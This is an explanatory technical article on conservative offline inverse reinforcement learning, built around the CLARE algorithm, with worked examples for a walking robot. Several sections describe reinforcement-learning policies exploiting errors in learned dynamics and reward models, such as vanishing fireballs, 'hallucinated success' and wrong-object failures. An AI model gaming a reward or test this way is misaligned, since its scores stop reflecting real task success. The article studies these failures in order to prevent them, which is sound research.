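# Conservative Reward Learning with Learned Dynamics Models: Lowering Rewards on Model Rollouts

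## Learning a reward from a fixed set of recordings

Conservative reward learning trains an agent from recordings of behaviour when nobody has written down what counts as success. A program fits a reward function, which scores each situation and action, so that a recorded expert scores well. The program then trains the agent to score well too, using a learned simulation of the agent's world. Limited data leave errors in both the reward and the simulation. The technique is conservative because it lowers the reward on what the simulation generates and raises it on what the recordings contain. The main example is the *CLARE* algorithm (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), whose name is short for "conservative model-based reward learning".

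One test task, Walker2d, is a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk forward without falling. One experiment combined 5,000 recorded steps from an expert controller with 50,000 from a mediocre one. Another combined 5,000 expert steps with 5,000 from a controller acting at random. On the task's own scoring, the expert recordings reach about 5,010, the mediocre ones about 3,496 and the random ones 1.9. The algorithm receives none of these scores and must infer what good walking is from the recorded movements alone.

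### The walking robot as a decision problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by scoring what they do. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the standard definitions in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A state s describes the robot at one instant, for example by the angles and speeds of its joints. An action a is what its motors do next. The environment's dynamics T(s′|s,a) give the probability of each next state s′, and a policy π(a|s) is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. For a walking robot, that number might increase with forward speed and be zero after a fall.

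Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of reward over time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. Yue and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100.

Reward scores a single step and leaves out what follows from it. The value function covers the rest: Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total after taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. It satisfies a recursion,

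Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's next action. Suppose the robot lunges forward and then topples. The lunge can have a high reward, because the robot moved fast for an instant, and a low value, because it spends the remaining time on the ground. The difference matters because some cautious methods lower values, whereas CLARE lowers rewards.

A policy also has an occupancy measure, which records how often, with discounting, it visits each pair:

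ρ^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

These frequencies sum to 1, and the policy's expected discounted total reward is the average of r under ρ^π, divided by 1 − γ. Anyone who knows the occupancy measure can therefore score the policy under any reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also rely on the fact that each valid occupancy measure in a given environment belongs to exactly one policy.

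A dynamics model T̂ is a learned approximation of T. It is trained on recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. A model rollout starts from a recorded state. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and the process repeats from there. CLARE's rollouts last five steps.

### Recordings with rewards and recordings without them

Levine and colleagues define offline reinforcement learning as learning from a dataset collected once, with no contact between the agent and the environment until training is over. Each entry holds a state, an action, the next state and the reward that followed. The agent must find a better policy for a goal that the recorded rewards already measure.

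In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the recordings contain no rewards. The learner must infer the reward function from the recorded behaviour and then, usually, train a policy on it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the example of a researcher who observes physicians' treatment decisions and wants to quantify the trade-off between risk and benefit behind them.

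Behavioural cloning is a simpler approach that skips the reward and copies the expert's action in each recorded state. Ho and Ermon report that it tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. Its errors compound because a slightly wrong step puts the robot in a posture that the expert never took, where the copied rule is less reliable and the next step is likely to be worse. A reward function scores whole sequences of behaviour, so it can give a high score to a recovery that no expert recording contains.

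CLARE uses two kinds of recording. Expert data come from a competent demonstrator and are the main evidence of the behaviour's goal. Diverse data come from another policy of mixed or lower quality. They are often easier to collect in bulk, and they mainly show what happens away from the expert's path, including the consequences of mistakes. They have no labels for how good each step was.

### The maximum-entropy objective

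CLARE builds on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Yue and colleagues write as a min-max problem:

min over r { max over π [ α H(π) + E_π[r(s,a)] ] − E_expert[r(s,a)] + ψ(r) }.

E_π and E_expert are averages under the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert. H(π) is the policy's entropy, the discounted average of −log π(a|s), which is large when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. α is the weight on entropy, and ψ(r) is a regulariser that penalises extreme reward functions.

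For a fixed reward, the inner maximisation finds the policy with the highest score, including a bonus for randomness. The outer minimisation then chooses the reward that gives this policy the smallest lead over the expert. Because the maximisation includes the expert's own policy, the whole expression, leaving ψ aside, cannot fall below α times the expert's entropy, and it equals that value exactly when the expert's policy is the best one available. Learning therefore means finding a reward that scores the expert above every other policy, while training a rival policy to score as well as it can under that reward.

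Without the entropy bonus, a reward of zero everywhere would be a perfect solution, since every policy would tie with the expert. The bonus prevents this by making the most random policy the best one under a zero reward, so any expert that acts less randomly scores below it.

For a fixed policy, apart from the regulariser, the reward enters the objective only as a weight on the difference between how often the policy and the expert visit each state-action pair. Each update therefore lowers the reward on pairs that the policy visits more often than the expert and raises it on pairs that the expert visits more often. CLARE modifies this update. Ho and Ermon, who write the same problem in terms of costs, prove that with no regulariser and full knowledge of the expert, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

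The inner maximisation makes the offline version hard. The expert recordings provide one estimate of the expert's frequencies, which can stay fixed. But the rival policy changes after every reward update, so its frequencies have to be estimated again. Researchers would ordinarily do this by running the robot each time, which requires what Yue and colleagues call "extensive online interactions with the environment". A fixed dataset cannot supply this experience, because the changed policy soon reaches postures that appear in none of the recordings. Offline methods have to get it from rollouts in the dynamics model. Errors in the model then affect both the policy's training on the rollouts and the reward update, which compares the rollouts with the expert data. The policy can also learn to exploit these errors.

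### Many rewards fit the same walk

Even perfect data would leave the reward undetermined. Reward ambiguity means that one behaviour can be optimal under many reward functions, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that it persists when the observer has complete information about optimal behaviour. The entropy bonus narrows the choice without settling it. Kang's lecture note states exactly how much freedom remains: in a given environment with a given discount factor, two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy if and only if they differ by a term of the form

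Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where Φ is any bounded function of the state, known as a potential.

The added term can give a bonus for falling that is a hundred times its bonus for staying upright, even though it favours no policy over any other. Suppose Φ is 10 when the robot is upright and 0 when it is on the ground, a fallen robot stays down, and γ is 0.99. The term then adds 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 for each step that keeps the robot upright, 10 for the step that tips it over, and nothing for each step on the ground. A robot that never falls receives 0.1 per step, which comes to 10 after discounting, and a robot that falls at once also receives 10.

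The cancellation holds only under the dynamics used to compute the term. If a faulty model leaves the robot standing after a lunge that should topple it, a policy in that model can collect the altered reward's bonus of 10 on every step, for a total of 1,000. No number of expert recordings from the real environment can distinguish the altered reward from the original, but training on the two rewards in a flawed model can produce very different policies.

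Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations for one reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine that reward up to a constant. Recordings of a single robot in a single setting lack both kinds of variation. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles the ambiguity by convention, using least squares to choose one representative reward to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and proves that the set of rewards consistent with them shrinks as demonstrations are added.

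Limited coverage widens the ambiguity, and *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) formalizes the reason. Checking that a reward makes the expert optimal requires comparing the expert's actions with the alternatives, which requires knowing where the alternatives lead. The data don't show this for actions that were never recorded, and even unlimited further recordings from the same policies would not help. The data can only bound the set of rewards that fit the expert under the true dynamics. The inner bound contains the rewards that fit under every possible dynamics consistent with the recordings, and the outer bound contains those that fit under at least one.

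Lazzati and colleagues' result for expert data alone explains much of the value of the poor recordings. Suppose the only recordings come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given time. They prove that any reward certain to fit must then score the expert's action at least as high as every other action in that state. The data don't rule out that an untried action leads to exactly the same place as the expert's action. If it did, the two would differ only in immediate reward, so a higher reward for the untried action would make the expert's choice a mistake.

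This rules out a natural reward for walking. A reward for speed might score a lunge above a careful step and penalise the lunge only through the fall that follows. Expert recordings contain no lunges, so they cannot guarantee that such a reward fits. If diverse data show that the lunge leads to a different state from the step, some reward that scores the lunge higher can be certain to fit. Lazzati and colleagues remark that with expert data alone, inverse reinforcement learning moves close to behavioural cloning. They also mention a reward that always fits, 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, but it adds no information beyond the recordings.

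### Scores for states outside the recordings

Reward extrapolation error occurs when the learned reward is wrong on states and actions that the recorded data do not cover, and so misguides the agent there. It is a practical failure of the fitted function, whereas ambiguity concerns what the data can determine in principle. Yue and colleagues attribute the error to the narrow coverage of expert demonstrations combined with the flexibility of the functions that represent the reward.

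CLARE represents the reward with a neural network, which returns a number for any input. The data shape the reward for a posture from the middle of an expert stride, but the reward for a robot leaning far back with one leg in the air depends on how the network happens to generalise from upright postures. If that reward is high, training will move the policy toward that posture, because the policy is trained to increase its reward.

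Value functions in offline reinforcement learning have a similar extrapolation problem, but recorded rewards constrain their estimates where data exist. Inverse reinforcement learning has no recorded rewards. Reward functions that agree on the expert's path can also disagree widely away from it, and the demonstrations provide no basis for choosing between them. With fewer recordings, more of the policy's training takes place where the reward is unconstrained and the dynamics model is least reliable.

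Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* that the data need not always cover every possible state and action, because an expert's behaviour occupies only a small region of them. Their guarantees require enough recorded transitions at every state-action pair the expert visits, but not elsewhere. This is much more realistic for a walking robot than full coverage. However, the policy still passes through other regions during training, and the reward must take some value there.

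Following the recordings too strictly causes the opposite problem. Ho and Ermon observe that in a large environment, a finite sample leaves most of the expert's estimated state-action frequencies at exactly zero. A policy that matched them exactly could never visit an unrecorded state-action pair, "simply due to lack of data", even if the expert would have gone there on the next walk. The robot would have no permitted response to a push that the expert didn't receive during the recordings. Conservative reward learning has to avoid both failures when it assigns rewards to states that nobody recorded.

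## How a policy exploits errors in a learned model

The walking robot practises in a dynamics model fitted to recorded steps. The model predicts the next posture well near those steps, but its predictions can be wrong far from them, where there are no data to correct it. Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well because of these wrong predictions and then does badly on the real robot. It happens because training keeps whatever raises the score, whether that is a good step or a favourable error in the model.

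### How training selects favourable errors

Policy training tries actions both near the recorded data and far from it, and shifts the policy toward those with the highest estimated value. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, and the update depends only on that sum.

The highest of many estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is unbiased. Suppose every action available to the robot is truly worth 100, and each estimate is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. With two actions, the higher estimate is 110 three times in four and 90 otherwise, so it averages 105. With ten actions, the highest estimate is 110 unless all ten are low, which happens once in 1,024 cases, so it averages 109.98, although the chosen action is still worth only 100. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten estimates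 is about 15 too high on average, and the best of a thousand is about 32 too high.

Choosing the actions with the highest estimated value also moves the policy away from the data. Suppose a careful step is worth 100, and the recorded data make its estimate exact. Ten unfamiliar lunges are worth 80 each, but each estimate is independently 30 too high or 30 too low. At least one lunge will almost always be overestimated at 110, so the policy will choose it over the careful step and lose 20 points of real value while appearing to gain 10.

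Training on more rollouts from the same model doesn't correct for its systematic errors. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies trained on model rollouts with a learned reward. If the reward contains fresh random noise that averages zero, the policy update still points in the right direction on average, and more rollouts reduce the noise in the update. A systematic error biases the update, however many rollouts are averaged. A fitted network's errors are mostly systematic, because it gives the same state the same wrong reward on every visit.

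Each part of the recursion Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)] can introduce errors. The dynamics model can predict a wrong next state s′, the learned reward r can be wrong even at a correct state, and the value Q(s′,a′) can be wrong at the state where a rollout stops. A better dynamics model fixes only the first of these errors.

### Wrong next states

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration of this problem in a video game where the player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player dies. They then trained the policy in this model instead of the game.

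In early runs, the controller found movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither effect exists in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails because it visits states away from the training data, where the model is wrong.

They then varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where a player acting at random averaged 210. At 1.15, it averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. The gap at 0.10 is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because the model's monsters failed to shoot no matter what the player did, so the controller didn't need to search for a flaw. The result at 1.15 suggests that randomness makes flaws harder to exploit,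 since a trick that depends on one exact prediction stops working reliably. Too much randomness also hurt performance, and at 1.30 the average in the real game fell to 753 steps.

Similar errors appear in models of physical robots. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid trained to pick up a box. In one model rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the box slid toward a distant hand. The researchers ran the policy that exploited these errors on the real robot and retrained the model on recordings of what happened. An offline learner cannot correct its model this way because it has no access to the robot.

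Wrong next states also compound. The model makes each prediction from its previous one, so an early error changes the input to everything that follows. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by L at each step. After k steps the error can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

If L is 1, that is 5ε after five steps and 50ε after fifty. If L is 1.2, it is about 7.4ε after five steps and about 45,000ε after fifty, by which point the prediction is useless as a guide to the real robot. The second case applies to a robot close to tipping over, because a small difference in its lean decides whether it falls.

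Each wrong posture then receives a wrong reward, and these errors add up over the rollout. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound in which the contribution from one-step prediction error can scale with the square of the rollout's length, while the contribution from the reward function's own error scales with the length. In the example with L = 1, the posture errors sum to 15ε over five steps and 1,275ε over fifty.

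Timor and colleagues bound the same effect for an endless discounted rollout. If J is a policy's total reward in the real environment and Ĵ its total in the learned one, then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors of the reward function and the dynamics model. L_f, L_r and L_π limit how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to changes in their inputs. With γ at 0.99, a reward error of 0.1 on every step can change the total discounted reward by 10. The factor on the dynamics error grows without limit as γL_f(1 + L_π) approaches 1, and the bound doesn't apply beyond that point.

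This formula uses the largest errors over all states and actions. That suits a policy that may reach any state, but a test on held-out recordings cannot measure these errors. The bound is also loose. Timor and colleagues found that it held in all 525 simulated cases they checked but was typically about 65 times the actual gap. It is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how much performance a policy will lose.

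Short rollouts limit compounding by restarting from a recorded state before the errors grow large. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how errors grow in a model that predicts video of a robot arm. On a standard measure of visual difference, the model's error rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. They therefore start some rollouts near the moments that determine whether a task succeeds, such as a grasp that the current policy often misses, so that the model doesn't have to predict everything leading up to them.

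Jiang and colleagues raised a robot's success rate on a set of long simulated tasks from 13.8 to 35.8 per cent, while an earlier method that also trained the policy in a video model left the rate unchanged. They also built a steadier video model and retrained it on new recordings of the improved policy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter predictions.

Exploitation can be avoided when predictions stay short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference between predicted and actual returns when swinging a two-link pendulum upright. It attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning after every real step, which give errors little time to build up. A policy trained entirely offline cannot correct itself against the real environment in this way during training.

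### Wrong values where rollouts stop

Cutting a rollout short creates a different problem, because most of a policy's return lies beyond the fifth step and must be replaced by a value estimate at the last state. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this estimate can fail even when the dynamics model is perfect.

An edge-of-reach state is one that some policy can reach on the final step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. Each value update moves Q(s,a) toward r + γQ(s′,a′). An edge-of-reach state appears in these updates only as the next state s′, so its value is used to update other values but is never updated itself. If that value is too high, the error passes back along the rollout, shrinking only by the factor γ at each step. With five steps and γ at 0.99, about 96 per cent of the error reaches the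 first generated state. The policy then shifts toward actions that lead to the overvalued state, and later updates spread the error further.

To test this, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics model in a standard offline training procedure with the true dynamics. They kept rollouts short and changed nothing else. They compared MOBILE, which penalises uncertainty in the dynamics model, with their own method, RAVL. RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate, which helps because the functions disagree most where no update has trained them. An expert scores about 100 on the benchmark.

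| Task and recorded data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Under the true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so MOBILE's penalty is zero, as the penalties of related methods such as MOPO and MOReL would be. Without its penalty, MOBILE fails badly on Walker2d and on some Hopper data, but hardly at all on Halfcheetah with medium data. By discouraging uncertain predictions, the penalties had apparently also been suppressing bad value estimates at the edge of the rollouts.

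The size of the value estimates supports the same conclusion. When the procedure used a learned model without a penalty, the estimates grew past 10^10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 10^8 per step. But on the Walker2d medium-expert dataset, rewards in the model averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards.

Sims and colleagues isolated the cause in a simpler experiment. They trained an agent to move across a plane under exact dynamics, with rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state and ignored the reward. When they supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, the agent learned the task. This changed the values of only 0.4 per cent of the states encountered in training.

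Dynamics errors can still matter despite these results. Sims and colleagues note that truncation is the main problem on these benchmarks because the learned models are unusually accurate over short rollouts, but that other tasks can have both problems. Their datasets also contain rewards, and they did not test CLARE. But CLARE also uses five-step rollouts, and the mechanism they describe limits what correcting rewards can achieve. Training never updates the value of any action at an edge-of-reach state, so even a very low reward for acting there would not directly affect the value estimate.

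### High rewards for impossible states

A learned reward can mislead a policy even without a faulty dynamics model. *CriticHack* (2026) compares robot policies trained to open a drawer, changing only the reward and keeping the task, layout and training algorithm the same. Training with the true reward raised only the success rate. Training with Robometer, a learned reward model that scores the robot's camera footage, raised both successes and wrong-object failures. It produced 9.2 ± 3.8 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training with the true reward. A second learned reward model also increased these failures in each of three training runs.

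In a real environment, a wrong reward can mislead the policy only at states that physics allows. A learned dynamics model removes this restriction. Suppose the reward network gives a high score to leaning far backward. A real robot can collect that reward only for an instant as it falls, but in a faulty model it can hold the pose and collect the reward on every step. The policy can be misled even if the reward is accurate for every posture a real robot can take, because the network also scores impossible postures that the model predicts.

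Adding a second source of error also increases the overestimate that comes from selecting the action with the highest estimate. If each of a thousand candidate actions has a value error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate is about 32 too high on average. An independent reward error of the same size raises this to about 46. In practice the two errors are unlikely to be independent, since both tend to be large where the recordings are sparse. A policy that moves away from the recorded data can therefore find places where both errors are large and raise its estimates.

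Such a failure is also harder to notice in offline inverse reinforcement learning. Sims and colleagues could compare the rewards in their model with the true rewards, but the offline setting has no true rewards. A rising score during training may therefore mean that the policy is walking better or that it is exploiting more of the model's errors.

*PlayWorld* (2026) learned a reward for task progress from a small number of demonstrations, then used it to fine-tune policies inside learned video models of a robot arm. One of these models was trained only on human demonstrations, which mostly succeed. Its most common mistake was "hallucinated success", in which the predicted video showed the task going well although the real attempt failed. Policies trained in this model learned to exploit the mistake, and their success rate on the real robot arm fell.

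A second model learned from 30 hours of the robot playing with objects on its own, including missed grasps, slips and collisions. Fine-tuning in this model raised real success rates by up to 65 per cent compared with fine-tuning in the demonstration-only model. The gain came partly from the type of data, not just the amount. When each model was trained on six hours of recordings, the play-trained model predicted missed grasps more accurately, and the two were about equally accurate on successes. This supports fitting the dynamics model to diverse data as well as expert data.

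### Scoring doubtful predictions as failures

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often robot models predict success for actions that fail. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and compared the models' predictions with the outcomes. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, a publicly released model predicted success for 79 per cent of 484 verified failures. Because no policy was searching for the model's errors in this test, the figure measures only the opportunity for exploitation.

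On a different set, LIBERO-10, the same model scored only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes, but it also scored 99.7 per cent of real successes as failures. It gave low scores to almost everything, so its scores did not distinguish good actions from bad ones. Conservative rewards can have the same problem, because subtracting the same amount from every action's score removes optimism without changing which action looks best.

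On LIBERO-Goal, Xu and colleagues reduced the share of failures that the model scored as successes by training it on verified failures as well as successes. The share fell to between 30 and 43 per cent across four training runs. In the run that reached 30 per cent, the chance that the model ranked a random success above a random failure rose from about 50 to 74 per cent, but the share of real successes it rejected also rose, from 31 to 38 per cent.

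When recordings of failures are missing, a learner can lower its scores where the model is uncertain. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, apply this idea to a safety filter, a program that monitors a robot's policy and substitutes a backup action when it predicts an accident. The filter chooses the backup action with the safest predicted future, so it too can favour actions that look safe only because the model is wrong. In one example, the recordings never showed a simulated car entering a dangerous region. When the car's actions would have taken it into that region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place, so the filter could treat the dangerous route as safe.

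To remedy this, they train several predictors and measure how much the predicted next states differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter counts the prediction as a failure even when the predicted state looks safe. They use held-out recordings to set the threshold so that the difference rarely exceeds it for familiar movements.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. Without a filter, 41 per cent of attempts failed. A filter that treated the dynamics model as accurate reduced this to 30 per cent, and the version that accounted for uncertainty reduced it to 20 per cent. The second version left more attempts unfinished, 8 per cent against 1 per cent, but successful attempts still rose from 68 to 72 per cent. Seo and colleagues also adapted two conservative value methods,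 CQL and COMBO, which lowered safety estimates without measuring uncertainty. CQL failed in 33 per cent of attempts and COMBO in 41 per cent, so in this task it mattered where the filter was cautious.

The threshold guarantees few false alarms on familiar movements, but not that the filter will catch every unfamiliar one. Predictors trained on the same recordings can all make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be inaccurate or biased inside the region the data cover, where the filter isn't meant to intervene.

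## The reward update: down on model rollouts, up on recorded data

CLARE's reward update lowers the reward on every state-action pair in the model's rollouts, whether or not the model is accurate there. The update uses estimates of model error only to set the weights on the recorded pairs.

The reward update alternates with policy training in the dynamics model. Each reward update holds the policy fixed and adjusts the reward network to reduce a loss that compares model rollouts with recorded data.

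### The terms of the loss

Yue and colleagues write the loss for a reward r, given the current policy π, as

L(r|π) = Z_β E_rollouts[r(s,a)] − E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_data[β(s,a) r(s,a)] + Z_β ψ(r).

E_rollouts is the average under the policy's occupancy measure in the learned dynamics model. E_expert is the average over the expert recordings, and E_data is the average over all recordings, expert and diverse. Training minimizes L, so it lowers the reward in terms with a plus sign and raises it in terms with a minus sign.

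The first two terms make the same comparison as the ordinary maximum-entropy update, with model rollouts in place of real experience.

The weighted term gives each recorded pair its own weight β(s,a). A positive weight raises the pair's reward, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of zero removes the pair from this term. Expert pairs also appear in the expert term, so a negative weight can cancel the increase that term gives them.

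The regulariser ψ(r) keeps the rewards finite. The other terms in the loss are linear in the reward, so without ψ(r), raising the reward on any state-action pair that the policy visits too rarely could lower the loss indefinitely. Yue and colleagues use the squared reward as the regulariser, which pulls every reward towards zero.

The factor Z_β equals 1 + E_data[β], which makes the total weight lowering rewards equal to the total weight raising them. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore leaves the sum of the three linear terms unchanged, so that sum depends only on differences between rewards. The regulariser sets the rewards' absolute level.

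The loss that the program computes differs in two places:

L(r) = Z_β E_buffer[r] + Z_β E_mix[r²] − E_expert[r] − E_data[β r].

E_buffer averages over a replay buffer, which stores rollouts from the current and all earlier training rounds. E_mix averages the squared reward over the recorded data and the buffer combined.

### The reward that minimises the loss

Yue and colleagues don't give a formula for the reward that minimises this practical loss, but one follows directly if the reward is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Let p be a pair's frequency in the rollouts, m its frequency in the mix, and t its target frequency,

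t = (expert frequency + β × frequency in all recorded data) / Z_β.

After division by Z_β, each pair contributes (p − t)r + mr² to the loss. The derivative with respect to r is p − t + 2mr, and setting it to zero gives

r = (t − p) / (2m).

The reward is positive for pairs the policy visits less often than the target and negative for pairs it visits more often. Its average over the mix is always zero, because t and p both sum to 1.

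Suppose the walking robot has only four state-action pairs. All weights β are zero, so the target is the expert's frequency. The buffer holds one batch of rollouts, and half the pairs in the mix come from the recordings and half from the buffer.

| State-action pair | Expert data (t) | All recorded data | Rollouts (p) | Mix (m) | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steady stride | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
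| Shuffle | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.350 | −0.29 |
| Recovery from a stumble | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| Lunge | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.150 | −1.00 |

The recovery scores twice as high as the stride, although the expert strides more than twice as often as it recovers. The recovery's score is higher because the policy performs only a third as many recoveries as the expert, but more than half as many strides. The higher score doesn't mean that the recovery is a better movement.

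The shuffle occurs in the diverse recordings but not in the expert ones. Its weight is zero, so its reward gets no upward push. The reward is −0.29, but it would be −1 without the diverse recordings. These recordings make the shuffle common in the mix, so the squared term pulls its reward more strongly towards zero. Diverse data therefore reduce the penalty on behaviour they contain, even when CLARE gives them no weight.

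The lunge occurs only in rollouts. Its target is zero and its frequency in the equal mix is half its frequency in the rollouts, so the formula gives −p/p, which is −1 for any p. Every pair that occurs only in rollouts gets this reward, however often the policy lunges and whether the lunge is a good recovery that no expert happened to need or makes the robot fall. This is also the lowest reward the formula allows under an equal mix, since the target is never negative.

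### How a network changes the picture

A similar formula appears in work on imitation in a real environment. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, penalise the squared reward on an equal mix of expert and policy data. They prove that the best reward is then

(expert frequency − policy frequency) / (expert frequency + policy frequency),

multiplied by a constant that sets the scale. With that constant at 1, this is the CLARE formula for expert recordings alone and zero weights.

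They also show that the same objective amounts to fitting labels by least squares, apart from an entropy term that doesn't affect the reward when the policy is fixed. Every expert sample has the label +1 and every policy sample the label −1. Completing the square in CLARE's practical loss, with zero weights and an equal mix, gives a version with diverse data:

½ E_buffer[(r + 1)²] + ½ E_data[(r − y)²] + constant.

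The label y is 0 for a diverse sample. For an expert sample, it is the total number of recorded steps divided by the number of expert steps. With 5,000 expert steps, the expert label is 2 if there are 5,000 diverse steps and 11 if there are 50,000. The expert label grows with the amount of diverse data because the squared term averages over all the recordings, so each expert sample has a smaller share of it.

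The label version is more useful for a real robot, whose exact posture almost never occurs twice. A table would store each sample's label, but a neural network has to give similar rewards to similar postures. Where expert and rollout samples are close together, the network's reward falls between their labels, at a value that depends on how many of each there are. In the four-pair example, this is why the stride's reward is 0.40, between the expert label of 2 and the rollout label of −1.

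State-action pairs that appear only in model rollouts are all labelled −1, so any difference in reward between them comes from how the network generalises. An unrecorded posture that resembles an expert stride may score well above −1 because nearby labels are high. This helps when good movements look like recorded ones, but it can mislead when a few degrees of lean separate a recovery from a fall. The network may score both postures alike, and the loss contains no information about which one ends well.

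Pairs that appear in neither the recordings nor the rollouts have no label. Al-Hafez and colleagues note that the reward for such pairs can take any value without affecting their objective. If the policy later reaches one of these pairs, the next reward update has to correct any error in its reward.

The network also never fully reaches the formula's values in one round, because Yue and colleagues take only five gradient steps between policy updates, with a small step size of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The formula gives the direction in which each round moves the reward, but the network's value on any one pair can still be far from the formula's.

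### Why the squared reward covers the rollouts

In their theoretical derivation, Yue and colleagues average the squared reward over the target distribution alone. The lunge has a target frequency of zero, so the squared term no longer covers it, and the lunge contributes only 0.3r to the loss, where r is its reward. The loss can then fall without limit as r goes to minus infinity. Averaging over the rollouts as well keeps the lunge's penalty finite.

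Al-Hafez and colleagues describe the same problem in an earlier method, IQ-Learn. In its theoretical form, IQ-Learn penalised the squared reward only on expert data. This made training unstable in tasks with continuous actions, so the practical version averaged the penalty over expert and policy data together. Al-Hafez and colleagues explain the improvement by proving that using the mixture bounds the optimal reward.

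Those bounds depend on the proportions of the mix. If recorded data make up a share λ of it, a pair that occurs only in rollouts gets −1 / (2(1 − λ)). When all the recordings are from the expert, a pair that occurs only in the recordings gets 1 / (2λ). With an equal mix, the bounds are −1 and 1.

Yue and colleagues define the mix as the union of the recordings and the buffer, but don't specify a sampling ratio. Their settings produce 12.5 million generated pairs per round, from 5,000 five-step rollouts in each of 500 epochs. If the program sampled in proportion to size, 10,000 recorded pairs would form less than 0.1 per cent of the mix. The formula would then give about −0.5 to a pair found only in rollouts and about 625 to a pair found only in expert data. Five small gradient steps would not bring the reward close to 625, but the objective would push rewards on expert data up strongly, with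 very little to counter it. The value of −1 therefore depends on the equal mix, but all unrecorded pairs in the rollouts would get the same value even if the mix were unequal.

### What old rollouts do

Yue and colleagues say they keep the replay buffer "for training stability". Without it, the loss would penalise a behaviour only while the policy kept producing it. Once the policy stopped lunging, new rollouts would contain no lunges, and the loss would no longer hold down the reward for lunging. Later updates to the network could let that reward drift upwards, and the policy could return to lunging.

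*Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues, 2016) describes this kind of forgetting in image generation. One network was trained to make synthetic images look real, while another was trained to tell the results from real photographs. When the second network trained only on the latest images, it could forget how to detect old flaws, and the first could then reintroduce them. To prevent this, the researchers took half of each batch of generated images from a store of earlier ones. Image generation is only an analogy for robot control, but both training procedures alternate in the way that causes the forgetting.

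In the four-pair example, suppose the policy improves until its next batch of rollouts has exactly the expert's frequencies of 0.70, 0, 0.30 and 0. If the loss used only this batch instead of the buffer, the formula would give the stride, the shuffle and the recovery a reward of zero. The lunge's reward would be undetermined, because the lunge would appear in neither the recordings nor the rollouts.

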